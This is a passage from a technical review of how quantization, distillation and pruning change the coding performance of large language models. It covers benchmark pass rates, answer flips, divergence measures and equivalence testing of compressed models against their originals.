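| Standard 3-bit | 3.8 | 90.43% | 61.95% | 88.55% | 36.21% | 88.10% | 46.23% |
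| Dynamic 3-bit | 3.6 | 92.80% | 63.15% | 89.38% | 36.76% | 89.50% | 47.89% |
| Standard 2-bit | 2.9 | – | – | 81.10% | 29.14% | 82.93% | 36.95% |
| Dynamic 2-bit | 2.7 | 92.93% | 61.40% | – | – | – | – |

On MBPP, R1's 2-bit copy scored higher than the baseline by one problem in 300, which is less than the variation of about 0.8 points between the baseline's own runs. It also scored 2.5 points higher than the standard 3-bit copy. On LiveCodeBench, the 2-bit copy scored 2.8 points below the baseline, a loss that testing only on MBPP would not have shown.

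The baseline also ran on different serving software, through online services (DeepSeek's for R1 and V3-0324, Tencent's for V3), while Zhao and colleagues ran the compressed copies themselves. Any difference in software, prompt template or settings could therefore affect the comparison. For all three models, the dynamic 3-bit copy scored 0.2 to 1.6 points higher than its baseline on both MBPP and MBPP+, so some of the small differences in the table probably have nothing to do with the number of bits.

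Comparisons among the compressed copies are clearer. The dynamic 3-bit copies are smaller than the standard ones but scored higher on MBPP and LiveCodeBench for all three models. Zhao and colleagues designed the dynamic 3-bit method themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

The 2-bit copies of V3 and V3-0324 lost six to seven points on MBPP, and 7.1 and 12.8 points on LiveCodeBench. A difference in serving software can't explain these losses, because the 2-bit copies also scored far below the 3-bit and 4-bit copies of the same models.

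R1's 2-bit copy used the dynamic method and V3's used the standard one, so the results don't establish that R1 tolerates compression better than V3. R1 may also catch some of its own mistakes during its long reasoning. Separating the two explanations requires testing both models with the same 2-bit method.

### Six 4-bit methods side by side

Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Quantize with Confidence?*, compared six 4-bit methods on CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using one greedy answer per problem. Besides the methods already described, they used QuIP#, which mixes the weights randomly before rounding to spread out the error, and BitsAndBytes, a software library that uses the NF4 format. They used three benchmarks. These are the pass rates on the Java problems from McEval, the smallest of the three, and on BigCodeBench, the largest, with a star for each significant difference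 from the baseline:

| Method | CodeLlama, 53 McEval Java problems | CodeLlama, 1,140 BigCodeBench problems | Qwen, 53 McEval Java problems | Qwen, 1,140 BigCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25% | 23% | 45% | 41% |
| AWQ | 23% | 22% | 45% | 41% |
| GPTQ | 34% | 21% | 32% | 41% |
| GGUF | 23% | 21% | 51% | 40% |
| BitsAndBytes | 25% | 18%* | 60% | 39% |
| AQLM | 34% | 27%* | 58% | 41% |
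| QuIP# | 8%* | 12%* | 32% | 32%* |

With BitsAndBytes, Qwen solved eight more of the 53 Java problems, a gain of 15 points that wasn't significant. With Holm's correction for six comparisons, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. In an exact two-sided test, eight gains and no losses would just have met that limit (p = 0.0078), but nine gains and one loss would not have (p = 0.021). With GPTQ, the same model solved seven fewer problems, which wasn't significant either.

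The only statistically significant result on these problems is CodeLlama's drop from 13 solved problems to four when compressed with QuIP#. The reported odds ratio of 19 is consistent with the compressed model failing nine problems that the original solved and solving no new ones, if we add half a problem to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

Afrin and colleagues made 60 such comparisons on five sets of problems and found five significant differences, four of them on BigCodeBench. They suggest that the effects of quantization are easier to detect on more complex tasks. A simpler explanation is that BigCodeBench has at least six times as many problems as any of the other sets.

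BigCodeBench therefore provides the best evidence in the study. QuIP# roughly halved CodeLlama's pass rate and cut Qwen's by nine points. AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF all stayed within about two points of the baseline. AWQ and GPTQ were within about a point of each other for both models, so the four-point gap that Kurtić and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't seem to be general.

Even BigCodeBench, with 1,140 problems, is too small to rule out a small loss. The published figures imply that 7% to 21% of its results flipped between pass and fail, depending on the model and method. At a flip rate of 10%, a two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 2.6 percentage points, but it would usually miss a drop of one point.

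To check for chance variation, Afrin and colleagues generated ten answers per problem with all seven versions of Qwen on McEval's 42 Python problems. Results didn't differ significantly between runs, and the researchers conclude that the differences between methods aren't noise. But repeated runs measure only how much a model's answers to the same problems vary, so they can't show how the methods would compare on other problems.

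CodeLlama's gain with AQLM is harder to explain. It is significant on a large benchmark, but rounding the weights shouldn't make a model better at coding. AQLM copies also beat their baselines in eight of the ten combinations of model and problem set. A difference in the evaluation setup could have lowered the baselines' scores. On one set of Python problems, all six compressed copies of Qwen wrote at least 38% more lines of code than the baseline. Six unrelated compression methods are unlikely to all make the code longer, so the baseline may have run with a different prompt or stopping rule.

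### Distilled and pruned models

DeepSeek also made a much smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples from R1's training data. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it scored 89.4% on MBPP, 3.3 points below R1, and 57.1% on LiveCodeBench, 7.1 points below R1.

At 16 bits per weight, the distilled model takes up about 64 GB. R1's 2-bit copy takes up 212 GB and scored about four points higher on both benchmarks, so it seems the better choice for someone with enough memory. Quantizing the distilled model had little effect. Even at three bits, its MBPP score fell by only 0.4 points, though its LiveCodeBench score fell by 1.9.

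A distilled model is more like a model from another family than a compressed copy. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B began as a Qwen model with its own training data, so leaked problems may affect its score and R1's differently.

The evidence on pruning is more indirect. Giagnorio and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by d'Aloisio and colleagues in which quantization preserved performance better than pruning or distillation. Kübler and colleagues tested a pruned Llama model, which lost 6.3 points on maths and gained on two other benchmarks, but they didn't test it on code. Because the effect varied so much between tasks, the loss on code could be much larger or smaller than the average suggests.

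### Do size and model family matter?

Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when compressed. Kurtić and colleagues quantized four Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and tested them on maths and science questions, with 20 answers per question. At four bits, the average score fell by 3.2 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1.1 for 7 billion, 0.8 for 14 billion and 0.4 for 32 billion. The steady trend within one family is good evidence, but it doesn't come from coding tests. Giagnorio and colleagues did test code generation, and report that larger models also lost less at two bits.

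But large models can also lose accuracy when compressed. V3-0324, which has 671 billion parameters, lost a quarter of its LiveCodeBench score at two bits. On HumanEval, the 4-bit copies of Llama 3.1 show no trend with size, since all the changes are small enough to be noise.

Studies disagree about which model family loses more when compressed. In Giagnorio and colleagues' Python results, CodeLlama lost 18% of its score at three bits and DeepSeek-Coder lost 10%, so DeepSeek-Coder seems to tolerate compression better. But in Nyamsuren's Lua tests, DeepSeek-Coder lost more. Its score fell from 45.9% at four bits to 27.8% at two, while CodeLlama's fell from 36.3% to 31.6%. Syntax errors made up most of DeepSeek-Coder's extra failures, rising from 8% of its programs to 35%. The two studies used different quantization methods, languages and model versions, and any of these could have changed which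 family lost more.

### Do harder tasks suffer more?

V3-0324's 2-bit copy lost twice as many points on LiveCodeBench as on MBPP. That doesn't necessarily mean that compression did more harm to its skill at hard problems, because the same loss of skill tends to lower a score near 90% by fewer points than a score near 50%.

If compression halves a model's odds of solving each problem, the pass rate falls most on problems that the model used to solve about half the time. A 95% chance of success is odds of 19 to 1. Halving those odds gives 9.5 to 1, or a 90.5% chance, which is a drop of 4.5 percentage points. A 50% chance falls to 33.3%, a drop of 16.7 points, while a 5% chance falls to 2.6%, a drop of only 2.4 points.

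V3-0324's scores fit this pattern closely. If we convert the overall scores into odds, its odds of success fell by about 40% on both MBPP and LiveCodeBench. For V3, the odds fell by 40% on MBPP and 28% on LiveCodeBench, so the harder benchmark actually suffered less by this measure. (The odds of an average score are only a rough guide, because each benchmark mixes easy and hard problems.)

Another reason HumanEval and MBPP are poor tests of compression for strong models is that a model that scores 95% has more ability than most of the problems require. Compression can remove much of that extra ability before the score changes.

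Afrin and colleagues found that CodeLlama was more likely to go from pass to fail on problems with longer and more varied prompts with five of the six compression methods. The strongest correlation was 0.33, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. They found almost no link for Qwen. They suggest that Qwen's larger training set made it more robust, but they didn't test this. CodeLlama may also have been closer to failing the problems with long prompts before compression, so that a small change was enough to make it fail.

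Compression could do more harm on real software projects because they take many steps. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and compression lowers the success rate of each step from 99% to 98%, the chance of finishing falls from 82% to 67%. An agent that runs tests and corrects its mistakes would lose less.

The available studies are too small to settle what compression does to pass rates. Afrin and colleagues tested compressed models on 374 functions from real open-source projects, including some that depend on other code in the same project. The compressed models scored between four points below and seven points above the baselines, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With fewer than 200 problems per language, the test could reliably detect only changes of about six points or more. *Beyond Accuracy* tested quantized coding agents on only 115 problems, so it could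 easily have missed a loss of five points.

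## What can change in a compressed model while its pass rate stays the same?

A compressed model can solve as many problems as its original without solving the same ones. If quantization makes a model fail ten HumanEval problems that it used to solve, and solve ten that it used to fail, its pass rate stays the same even though 20 of the 164 results (12%) have changed.

*Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* shows a 4-bit AWQ copy of the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder passing one problem that the original failed and failing another that the original passed. For a HumanEval problem about checking dates, the original wrote a long, faulty function, and the copy wrote a shorter one that works. The other problem is to remove certain letters from a string and check whether the result is a palindrome. The original solved it, but the copy failed because it checked the unaltered string.

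When two models both score high, few problems can flip between them. If each solves 156 of HumanEval's 164 problems, each fails eight, so they can differ on at most 16. A low flip count on a saturated benchmark is therefore poor evidence that two models behave alike.

### Flip counts on code

Flip counts for HumanEval and MBPP are scarce. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) analysed 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, but gives no flip rate for either benchmark.

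In *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026) tested program repair with six models under 13 quantization settings, using two sets of faulty Java functions. One set is HumanEval, translated into Java with planted bugs. The other has 525 real bugs from open-source projects, taken from the Defects4J collection. Each model had ten attempts per bug, and a bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed all the tests.

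On Defects4J, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fixed 61 bugs and a 4-bit copy fixed 58, but only 29 of those bugs were the same. The copy failed on 32 bugs that the original fixed and fixed 29 that the original didn't, so the outcome changed for 61 bugs even though the total fell by only three.

Some of that turnover could be chance, because the models sampled their answers at random, though at a low temperature. Chance seems to have played a small part, judging by another copy that kept its weights at full precision and stored only its record of earlier tokens (the KV cache) in 8 bits. That copy fixed 60 bugs, and its published overlap score implies that the original also fixed about 56 of them. Chance and mild compression together therefore changed the result on about nine bugs. A copy with a 4-bit cache also fixed 60 bugs, but shared only about 44 with the original.

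For 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, at least one compressed copy fixed more bugs than the original. This is only weak evidence that quantization helps, because with 13 copies, harmless flips alone would put some ahead of the original.

### Why gains nearly match losses

Compression can correct almost as many of a model's answers as it spoils, so its accuracy barely changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant (which quantizes both weights and activations) and the 8-bit and 4-bit modes of BitsAndBytes. On seven tasks, average accuracy stayed within about two points of the 16-bit original, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Only 8-bit GPTQ caused a negligible number of flips.

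Six of those seven tasks were multiple choice, where the model picks the option with the highest predicted probability. Dutta and colleagues define the top margin as the difference in probability between the two most probable options. Quantization shifts the probabilities slightly, so an answer is most likely to change when the margin is small. Margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. On MMLU, the general knowledge exam, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong.

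Wrong answers therefore change more often. With 4-bit BitsAndBytes, this model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose it started with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its 400 wrong answers. If it picked at random among the other three options, a third of those changes would be to the right answer, a gain of about 18. The score would fall by 1.2 points while 4.8% of the results flipped. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third of changed wrong answers become right, which brings gains and losses closer together.

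Dutta and colleagues didn't count flips on any tasks that involved writing code. A coding problem doesn't have four options to choose from, so a wrong program that changes will usually still be wrong. But gains and losses could still balance in a similar way on problems that a model solves in about half its samples, because a slight change in probabilities can turn a failure under greedy decoding into a pass as easily as the reverse.

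GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution to a maths problem, was the closest of those tasks to coding. With BitsAndBytes, 12% to 30% of GSM8K results flipped, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA, a set of easier factual questions. In general, harder tasks and smaller models had more flips.

### Do flips mean that a model is worse?

Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a sign of damage that accuracy misses. They argue that a compressed model should mimic its original, so evaluators should measure the distance between the two as well as their scores. When GPT-4 judged the models' conversations, it gave lower ratings to compressed models with many flips. They concede that accuracy alone might be enough when the intended use closely matches the benchmark.

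Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur when the model has not changed, and that only having more losses than gains shows that it got worse. In their tests, a rule that rejects any copy with at least 5% flips would have rejected an 8-bit copy of the small Llama model that had 8.7% flips but no measurable loss. It would also have accepted an 8-bit copy of the large model that had only 4.2% flips but a clear loss of 0.61 points.

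Kübler and colleagues are right on the narrow question of whether a model got worse. Someone choosing a model for new work has little reason to care which problems its uncompressed version solved.

Flips matter more when the compressed copy replaces a model already in use. A company may have tested its prompts on the original and built other software around its answers. Each loss can then break something that worked, and a gain elsewhere doesn't repair it. Flips also matter more when the losses fall mostly on one kind of task. A copy that loses ten string problems and gains ten maths problems is worse than the original for someone who mainly processes text.

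It is best to compare a replacement's flips with how often the original's results flip when it is rerun. The small Llama model that Kübler and colleagues tested flipped on 1.3% of questions in a plain rerun, so the copy that flipped on 8.7% behaved noticeably differently even though its average was intact.

Many answers can also flip when the score changes by only a few points. In Singh's collection of exam-style, reasoning and maths tests, the median flip rate was 12.0% and the median change in score was 2.2 points. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but 128 of those still contained flips. In the most extreme case, a 4-bit model lost correct answers on 34 of 198 questions and gained them on 34 others.

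This gap between flips and score changes isn't in itself evidence of damage. If 12% of HumanEval results flipped at random, with losses and gains equally likely, the score would typically move by about 1.8 points, or three problems. Newer methods cause fewer flips. The median flip rate was 13.7% for compressed models that volunteers made from 2023-era originals, and 4.8% for later compressed versions of Llama 3.1 from Neural Magic and Red Hat.

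Two compressed copies can differ just as much. Singh made 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their average scores were 0.6 points apart, but their results differed on 17.7% of the problems. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, drawing a new calibration sample from the same text reversed the ranking of the two methods.

### *The Illusion of Equivalency*

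Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a measure called correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right. They show that this share can vary widely even when the models' scores are equal. Two models that each score 60% could both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. They tested four models with three to eight billion parameters, in llama.cpp formats from eight bits down to two, on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

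Their headline figure needs correcting. The highest agreement they found was 68.2%, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B on a set of science questions called ARC, and they conclude that the other 31.8% of decisions flipped. But that remainder includes the questions that both models got wrong. The flip rate follows from the two scores and the agreement:

flip rate = original's score + copy's score − 2 × agreement.

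The original scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so the flip rate is 80.8 + 71.0 − 136.4 = 15.4%. Losses account for 12.6 points of this and gains for 2.8.

Even the 15.4% may not be due to quantization. The 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 17 points below its original on ARC, while the 8-bit copy of Vicuna-7B scored 10.5 points above its original. Scores hardly changed between eight bits and four. Perplexity also jumped from the original to eight bits and changed much less from there to four. Rounding to eight bits should do very little harm, so the originals and the copies probably ran with different setups.

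In the study's example of equal scores, Vicuna-7B scored 52% on Winogrande both before and after 6-bit quantization, yet about 45% of its results flipped. Each Winogrande question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. A model that is close to guessing will rate the two options almost equally on many questions, and flips on those questions don't show that it lost any knowledge.

### Comparing next-token probabilities

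A flip registers a change only if it turns a pass into a failure or the reverse. To detect smaller changes, researchers compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. Let p(v) be the original's probability for token v, and q(v) the copy's. Two common measures are total variation (TV) and KL divergence:

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where both sums run over all tokens. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. KL divergence grows fastest when the copy gives very little probability to a token that the original considers likely. Both are zero if the models agree exactly.

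Suppose that a program has reached a comparison and the only possible tokens are `<` and `<=`:

| | Original: `<`, `<=` | Copy: `<`, `<=` | TV | KL | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.010 | Changes to `<=` |
| Clear preference | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.029 | Stays `<` |

The total variation is the same in both cases, but the KL divergence is about three times as large in the case where the greedy choice doesn't change. Neither measure can show whether the greedy choice changes at a single token unless the margin is also known, though averages over many tokens are more useful.

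*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured such averages for 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The alterations included rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio gave each copy and its original the same text at every position, so that one changed token couldn't affect later comparisons, and counted how often the most probable token changed.

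The share of token choices that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a range of 0.89 to 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore means that about 2.1% of choices change. If the changes were independent, at least one choice would change in 88% of 100-token programs. The real share is lower because changes tend to cluster, but a compressed model will still often write a different program from its original, even when both programs pass.

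KL divergence is harder to convert into a number of changed choices than total variation is. Halving a small disturbance halves the total variation but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter, so the number of changed choices grows with the square root of KL. The ratio between the two varied fourfold across models and types of text, largely because KL is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. When Felicio compared copies across different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL had more changed choices in 11% of pairs, compared with 1% for total variation.

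The results on code were weaker. Felicio registered predictions in advance for Python solutions to MBPP problems. For eight of the original models, the ratio of changed choices to total variation held up well, at 0.98 to 1.05, but three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of the models. In a further test on three new models, the ratio on code fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and was just below the predicted range for Granite.

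These measures are most useful when exact agreement is the goal. Speculative decoding, for example, saves time by having a small model draft several tokens and a large one keep those that match its own. On MBPP and GSM8K prompts, total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens under greedy decoding with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%.

Measures of how much a model's output changed, such as KL divergence, don't show whether a program got worse. Renaming a variable throughout a function is harmless, but changing one `<` to `<=` can break it. Felicio compares two copies of Gemma-3-4B pruned in different ways. They had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same share of changed choices, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

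Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and flips on MMLU. The correlation is probably weaker for code, because a program's result depends on many tokens, whereas each MMLU answer is decided by a single token.

### Bugs, style and complexity

Two programs that pass the same tests can differ in how easy they are to read and maintain. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* looked for such differences with static analysis, which checks code without running it. It tested three sizes each of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, before and after 4-bit AWQ quantization, on Python and Java problems from HumanEval and McEval. Four tools checked the resulting code for likely bugs, poor style and unnecessary complexity.

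The study reports that quantized models had 6% fewer "quality issues" on McEval's Python problems, 2,892 compared with 3,084. But most of that total isn't issues at all. It adds together the warnings from one tool, SonarCloud, and two complexity scores, which rise with every branch and loop in a program. Separating them gives a different picture, summed here over the six models:

| | HumanEval, 16-bit | HumanEval, 4-bit | McEval, 16-bit | McEval, 4-bit |
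|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings (bugs, maintainability, security) | 173 | 167 | 165 | 164 |
| Complexity scores | 5,908 | 6,059 | 2,919 | 2,728 |

The number of warnings barely changed on either benchmark. Complexity fell on McEval but rose on HumanEval. Nearly half of the fall on McEval came from the smallest DeepSeek-Coder model, which wrote 14% less code after quantization.

Only general warnings from one Python tool and style warnings from the Java tool changed significantly in the study, and both effects were small or negligible. This is reasonable evidence that 4-bit AWQ doesn't make short functions much messier, though the tests could have missed modest changes.

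Warnings about slow code are a possible exception. Their total for the largest CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder models rose from 27 to 61 on the Java version of HumanEval but fell from 12 to 8 on McEval's Java problems, so the increase may be due to chance.

Two of the researchers also rated 100 programs from the 4-bit CodeLlama-34B by hand. They judged that 27 had poor readability and 18 had poor consistency in their names and text. They suggest that quantization slightly reduces readability, but they rated no programs from the original model, so the ratings can't show a change.

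### Security

HumanEval is a poor test for security flaws because its functions don't handle passwords, untrusted files or network connections. SonarCloud flagged only five pieces of security-sensitive code in the Python solutions from the six original models and six in those from the quantized models.

*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) used a more revealing task, in which models write shell commands that install software packages. A model sometimes names a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious software under that name. Models invented packages more often at lower precision. The real packages that 4-bit models named were also more likely to have known vulnerabilities, especially with larger models. 8-bit quantization had a neutral or slightly positive effect.

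The study describes the real packages as scarce, so the vulnerability rates may be based on small samples. Still, a compressed model could match its original on every HumanEval problem and be more dangerous at this task, because none of the problems involves installing anything.

### Longer answers and slower runs

Moderate compression doesn't seem to increase the number of tokens a model needs to reach the same result. Such an increase would cancel some of the savings. *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* (2025) measured reasoning length on HumanEval and MBPP and found little change at eight bits in most configurations. In the smaller of its two models, 8-bit quantization reduced repetitive output in the slow-thinking mode by 12.2 percentage points.

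*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that answers stayed close to the original model's in length with 4-bit weights alone, or with 8-bit weights and activations. Answers grew longer, mostly in small models, with 3-bit weights or with 4-bit weights and activations. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), one Qwen-based model used about 16,000 tokens per LiveCodeBench answer at both 16 and 4 bits, and 19,000 to 21,000 at 3 bits. But its pass rate also fell by more than ten points at 3 bits, so the score would already have indicated a problem.

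The extra work caused by compression may be harder to detect from pass rates when an agent can run and revise its code. *Beyond Accuracy* looked at problems that an agent solved both before and after AWQ quantization. The original agent solved eight of them in one attempt, but the compressed agent needed several rounds for all eight. That is a small sample, but a solution counts the same toward the pass rate whether it took one attempt or several.

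Compressed models aren't always faster. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that quantization cut memory use by up to 85%, but every compressed copy took 10% to 886% longer than its original. They ran one prompt at a time with default settings, and suggest that the hardware and software favour uncompressed models. Other setups may give very different results.

### Less common languages

A compressed model that matches the original's score in Python may not match it in other programming languages. Nyamsuren tested quantized models in Lua because quantization may do more harm in languages that are rare in the training data, but didn't run a matching test in Python.

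*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) offers some support from human languages. It tested four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in up to 23 languages. Quantization affected the languages differently, and automatic metrics severely underestimated the damage. This matters to people who write prompts in languages other than English, but it may not carry over to programming languages because their grammar is much simpler.

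Researchers could test whether quantization does more harm in rare programming languages by using the existing translations of HumanEval and MBPP into 18 languages. They could run the same model on the same problems in Python and Lua, at 16 bits and at four. If the harm is greater in rare languages, the problems the model stops solving at four bits should outnumber those it starts solving by more in Lua than in Python.

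## How can a compressed model be shown to match its original?

Small benchmarks miss most small losses, so the lack of a significant difference in scores doesn't show that a compressed model matches its original, though people often argue that it does. At a 10% flip rate, if compression lowered the true pass rate by three points, about two thirds of HumanEval runs would still show no significant drop.

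In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) says that researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect, and recommends testing directly for the absence of a meaningful effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test on a sample can show that a difference is exactly zero. But an evaluator can show that the difference is smaller than a chosen amount, called the equivalence margin.

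### Equivalence testing

The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests. One checks whether the results rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain that large. If both succeed at the 5% level, the two models are equivalent within the margin. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

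With one answer per problem, a flip rate of f and N problems, the interval extends about 1.64 × √(f/N) to each side. For HumanEval at a 10% flip rate, that is 1.64 × √(0.10/164), or about 4 points. So even if both models get the same score, the compressed one could still be about 4 points worse. At the same flip rate, a margin of 2 points needs about 680 problems, slightly more than HumanEval and MBPP's test set combined.

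Those 680 problems are enough only if the measured difference happens to be exactly zero. Two equally good models will usually get slightly different scores, so a realistic plan needs more:

| Margin | Problems needed if the measured difference is zero | For an 80% chance of showing that the copy isn't worse | For an 80% chance of showing equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,710 | 6,180 | 8,560 |
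| 2 points | 680 | 1,550 | 2,140 |
| 3 points | 300 | 690 | 950 |

(All figures assume 10% flips, and the last two columns assume that the models are truly equal.)

Singh publishes similar tables for other benchmarks, but the formula used there for an equivalence test gives the figures in the third column. With 1,550 problems, two equal models would pass that test only about 60% of the time.

The third column is for a non-inferiority test, which rules out only a loss. That is usually enough for a compressed model, since an improvement is rarely a problem. The two-sided test makes sense when the compressed model has to behave like the original. It can also reveal a faulty setup that makes the compressed model look much better.

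Two models' scores can differ by a statistically significant amount and still count as equivalent if the difference is shown to fall within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026) uses a margin of ten points to compare each model's scores on matching English and Korean puzzles. Four of the 12 models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, so all 12 counted as equivalent across the languages.

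Of the 309 comparisons in Singh's collection that involve newer compressed models, 78% were too small to show either equivalence within two points or a significant difference. Another 17% showed equivalence, and 6% showed a significant difference. (Three comparisons showed both.)

### Choosing the margin

A margin should reflect the smallest difference that would matter. For back pain, researchers use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point. Pass rates have no such standard, but a margin can be based on how the alternatives to the compressed model score. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) used a margin of three points for the Qwen2.5-Coder models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored at least 5.2 points higher than the 3-billion one at the same 4-bit to 8-bit settings,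 so a three-point loss would cancel only part of the larger model's advantage.

The same margin allows a larger relative increase in failures when the original model's score is higher. A drop from 60% to 58% raises the number of failures by 5%, but a drop from 95% to 93% raises it by 40%. A two-point margin may therefore be too wide for a strong model on HumanEval.

An evaluator should fix the margin before seeing any results. Halving the margin quadruples the number of problems needed, which makes it tempting to choose one that the results already meet. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original, from method papers, model pages and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured score or recovery rate. Singh considers the claims poorly supported but doesn't call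 any of them false.

Patodiya's study is a rare equivalence test on code. It compared 4-bit copies with the most precise version tested at each size, using one greedy answer to each of the 542 problems in HumanEval+ and MBPP+:

| Parameters | Points lost at 4 bits | 90% interval | Result with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.3 | 0.9 to 5.7 | Not shown |
| 1.5 billion | −0.2 | −2.6 to 2.2 | Equivalent |
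| 3 billion | −1.3 | −3.1 to 0.6 | Not worse, possibly better |
| 7 billion | 0.7 | −1.1 to 2.6 | Equivalent |

The 7-billion-parameter baseline was an 8-bit copy, because the laptop couldn't run the 16-bit one. The widths of the intervals imply that between 7% and 12% of the results flipped, so the 10% used above is realistic.

Patodiya acknowledges choosing the margin after seeing the data. The conclusions are the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, but with a two-point margin, only the 3-billion-parameter copy would pass even the one-sided test. Correcting for testing four model sizes also leaves the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter results borderline, with p-values of 0.041 or 0.051 depending on the correction method.

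These results apply to the particular files tested, not to 4-bit quantization in general. Patodiya's "4-bit" files for models with 1.5 billion parameters or more store about five bits per weight on average. Patodiya cites a test by Melton on the same 542 problems in which 4-bit copies in another format, MLX, were significantly worse than their originals at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. One 3-bit file of the 3-billion-parameter model was broken and solved seven problems.

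### Two meanings of "lossless"

Some methods compress a model without changing any weight, but they save much less memory than lossy methods, typically reducing each weight from 16 bits to about 11. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) proposes two looser definitions of "lossless" for models that lose some precision.

A copy is *task-lossless* if its benchmark scores stay within the original's own run-to-run variation. In practice, Helcig and colleagues require an average recovery of at least 99% over a set of benchmarks. A copy is *distribution-lossless* if its next-token probabilities are practically indistinguishable from the original's. The researchers measure this with the expected acceptance rate, which is one minus the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over many positions. Their usual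 threshold is 0.99, at which the two models could agree on 99% of tokens if their random draws were matched as closely as possible.

Their quantization method gives more bits to the layers where rounding does the most harm, and it searches for the smallest copy that meets each target:

| Model | Bits per weight, task-lossless | Average recovery | Bits per weight, distribution-lossless | Average recovery |
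|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 100.3% | 5.70 | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 99.6% | 4.98 | 100.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 99.1% | 5.19 | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 99.1% | 6.55 | 99.9% |

The figures for Qwen3.5-27B leave out layers that stayed at 16 bits, so its true averages are higher.

The 99% rule is looser than the idea behind it because it uses an average, so a model's other scores can make up for a loss on one test. The 3.59-bit copy of Llama counts as task-lossless even though it fell from 70.8% to 68.3% on MMLU-Pro. If the test used all 12,032 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 points even if 20% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, so the loss is about six standard errors.

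Run-to-run variation is also a poor margin to use on a small benchmark, because the noisier the test, the larger the loss that falls within the margin.

The evidence for code is indirect, because the seven benchmarks behind these recovery rates cover reasoning, maths, knowledge and instruction-following, but not programming. Helcig and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP only in a separate experiment, in which they added random noise to models' weights. Scores held steady while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01, and code and maths were among the more sensitive subjects. The distribution-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B has a divergence of 0.0023, well below that limit. An ordinary 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 8B had a divergence of 0.028 and an acceptance rate of 0.938, so it meets neither threshold.

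Even a distribution-lossless copy will sometimes write a different program from the original, but checking for this stricter standard can reveal drawbacks that scores don't measure. On GSM8K, the task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than the original but generated 2.2% more reasoning tokens, while the distribution-lossless copy generated no more than the original.

### Controls for the test itself

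An evaluator also needs to know that the test can detect a real loss and doesn't report a false one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) included both checks in one experiment. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 220 prompts in five subjects, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated every answer from 1 to 7.

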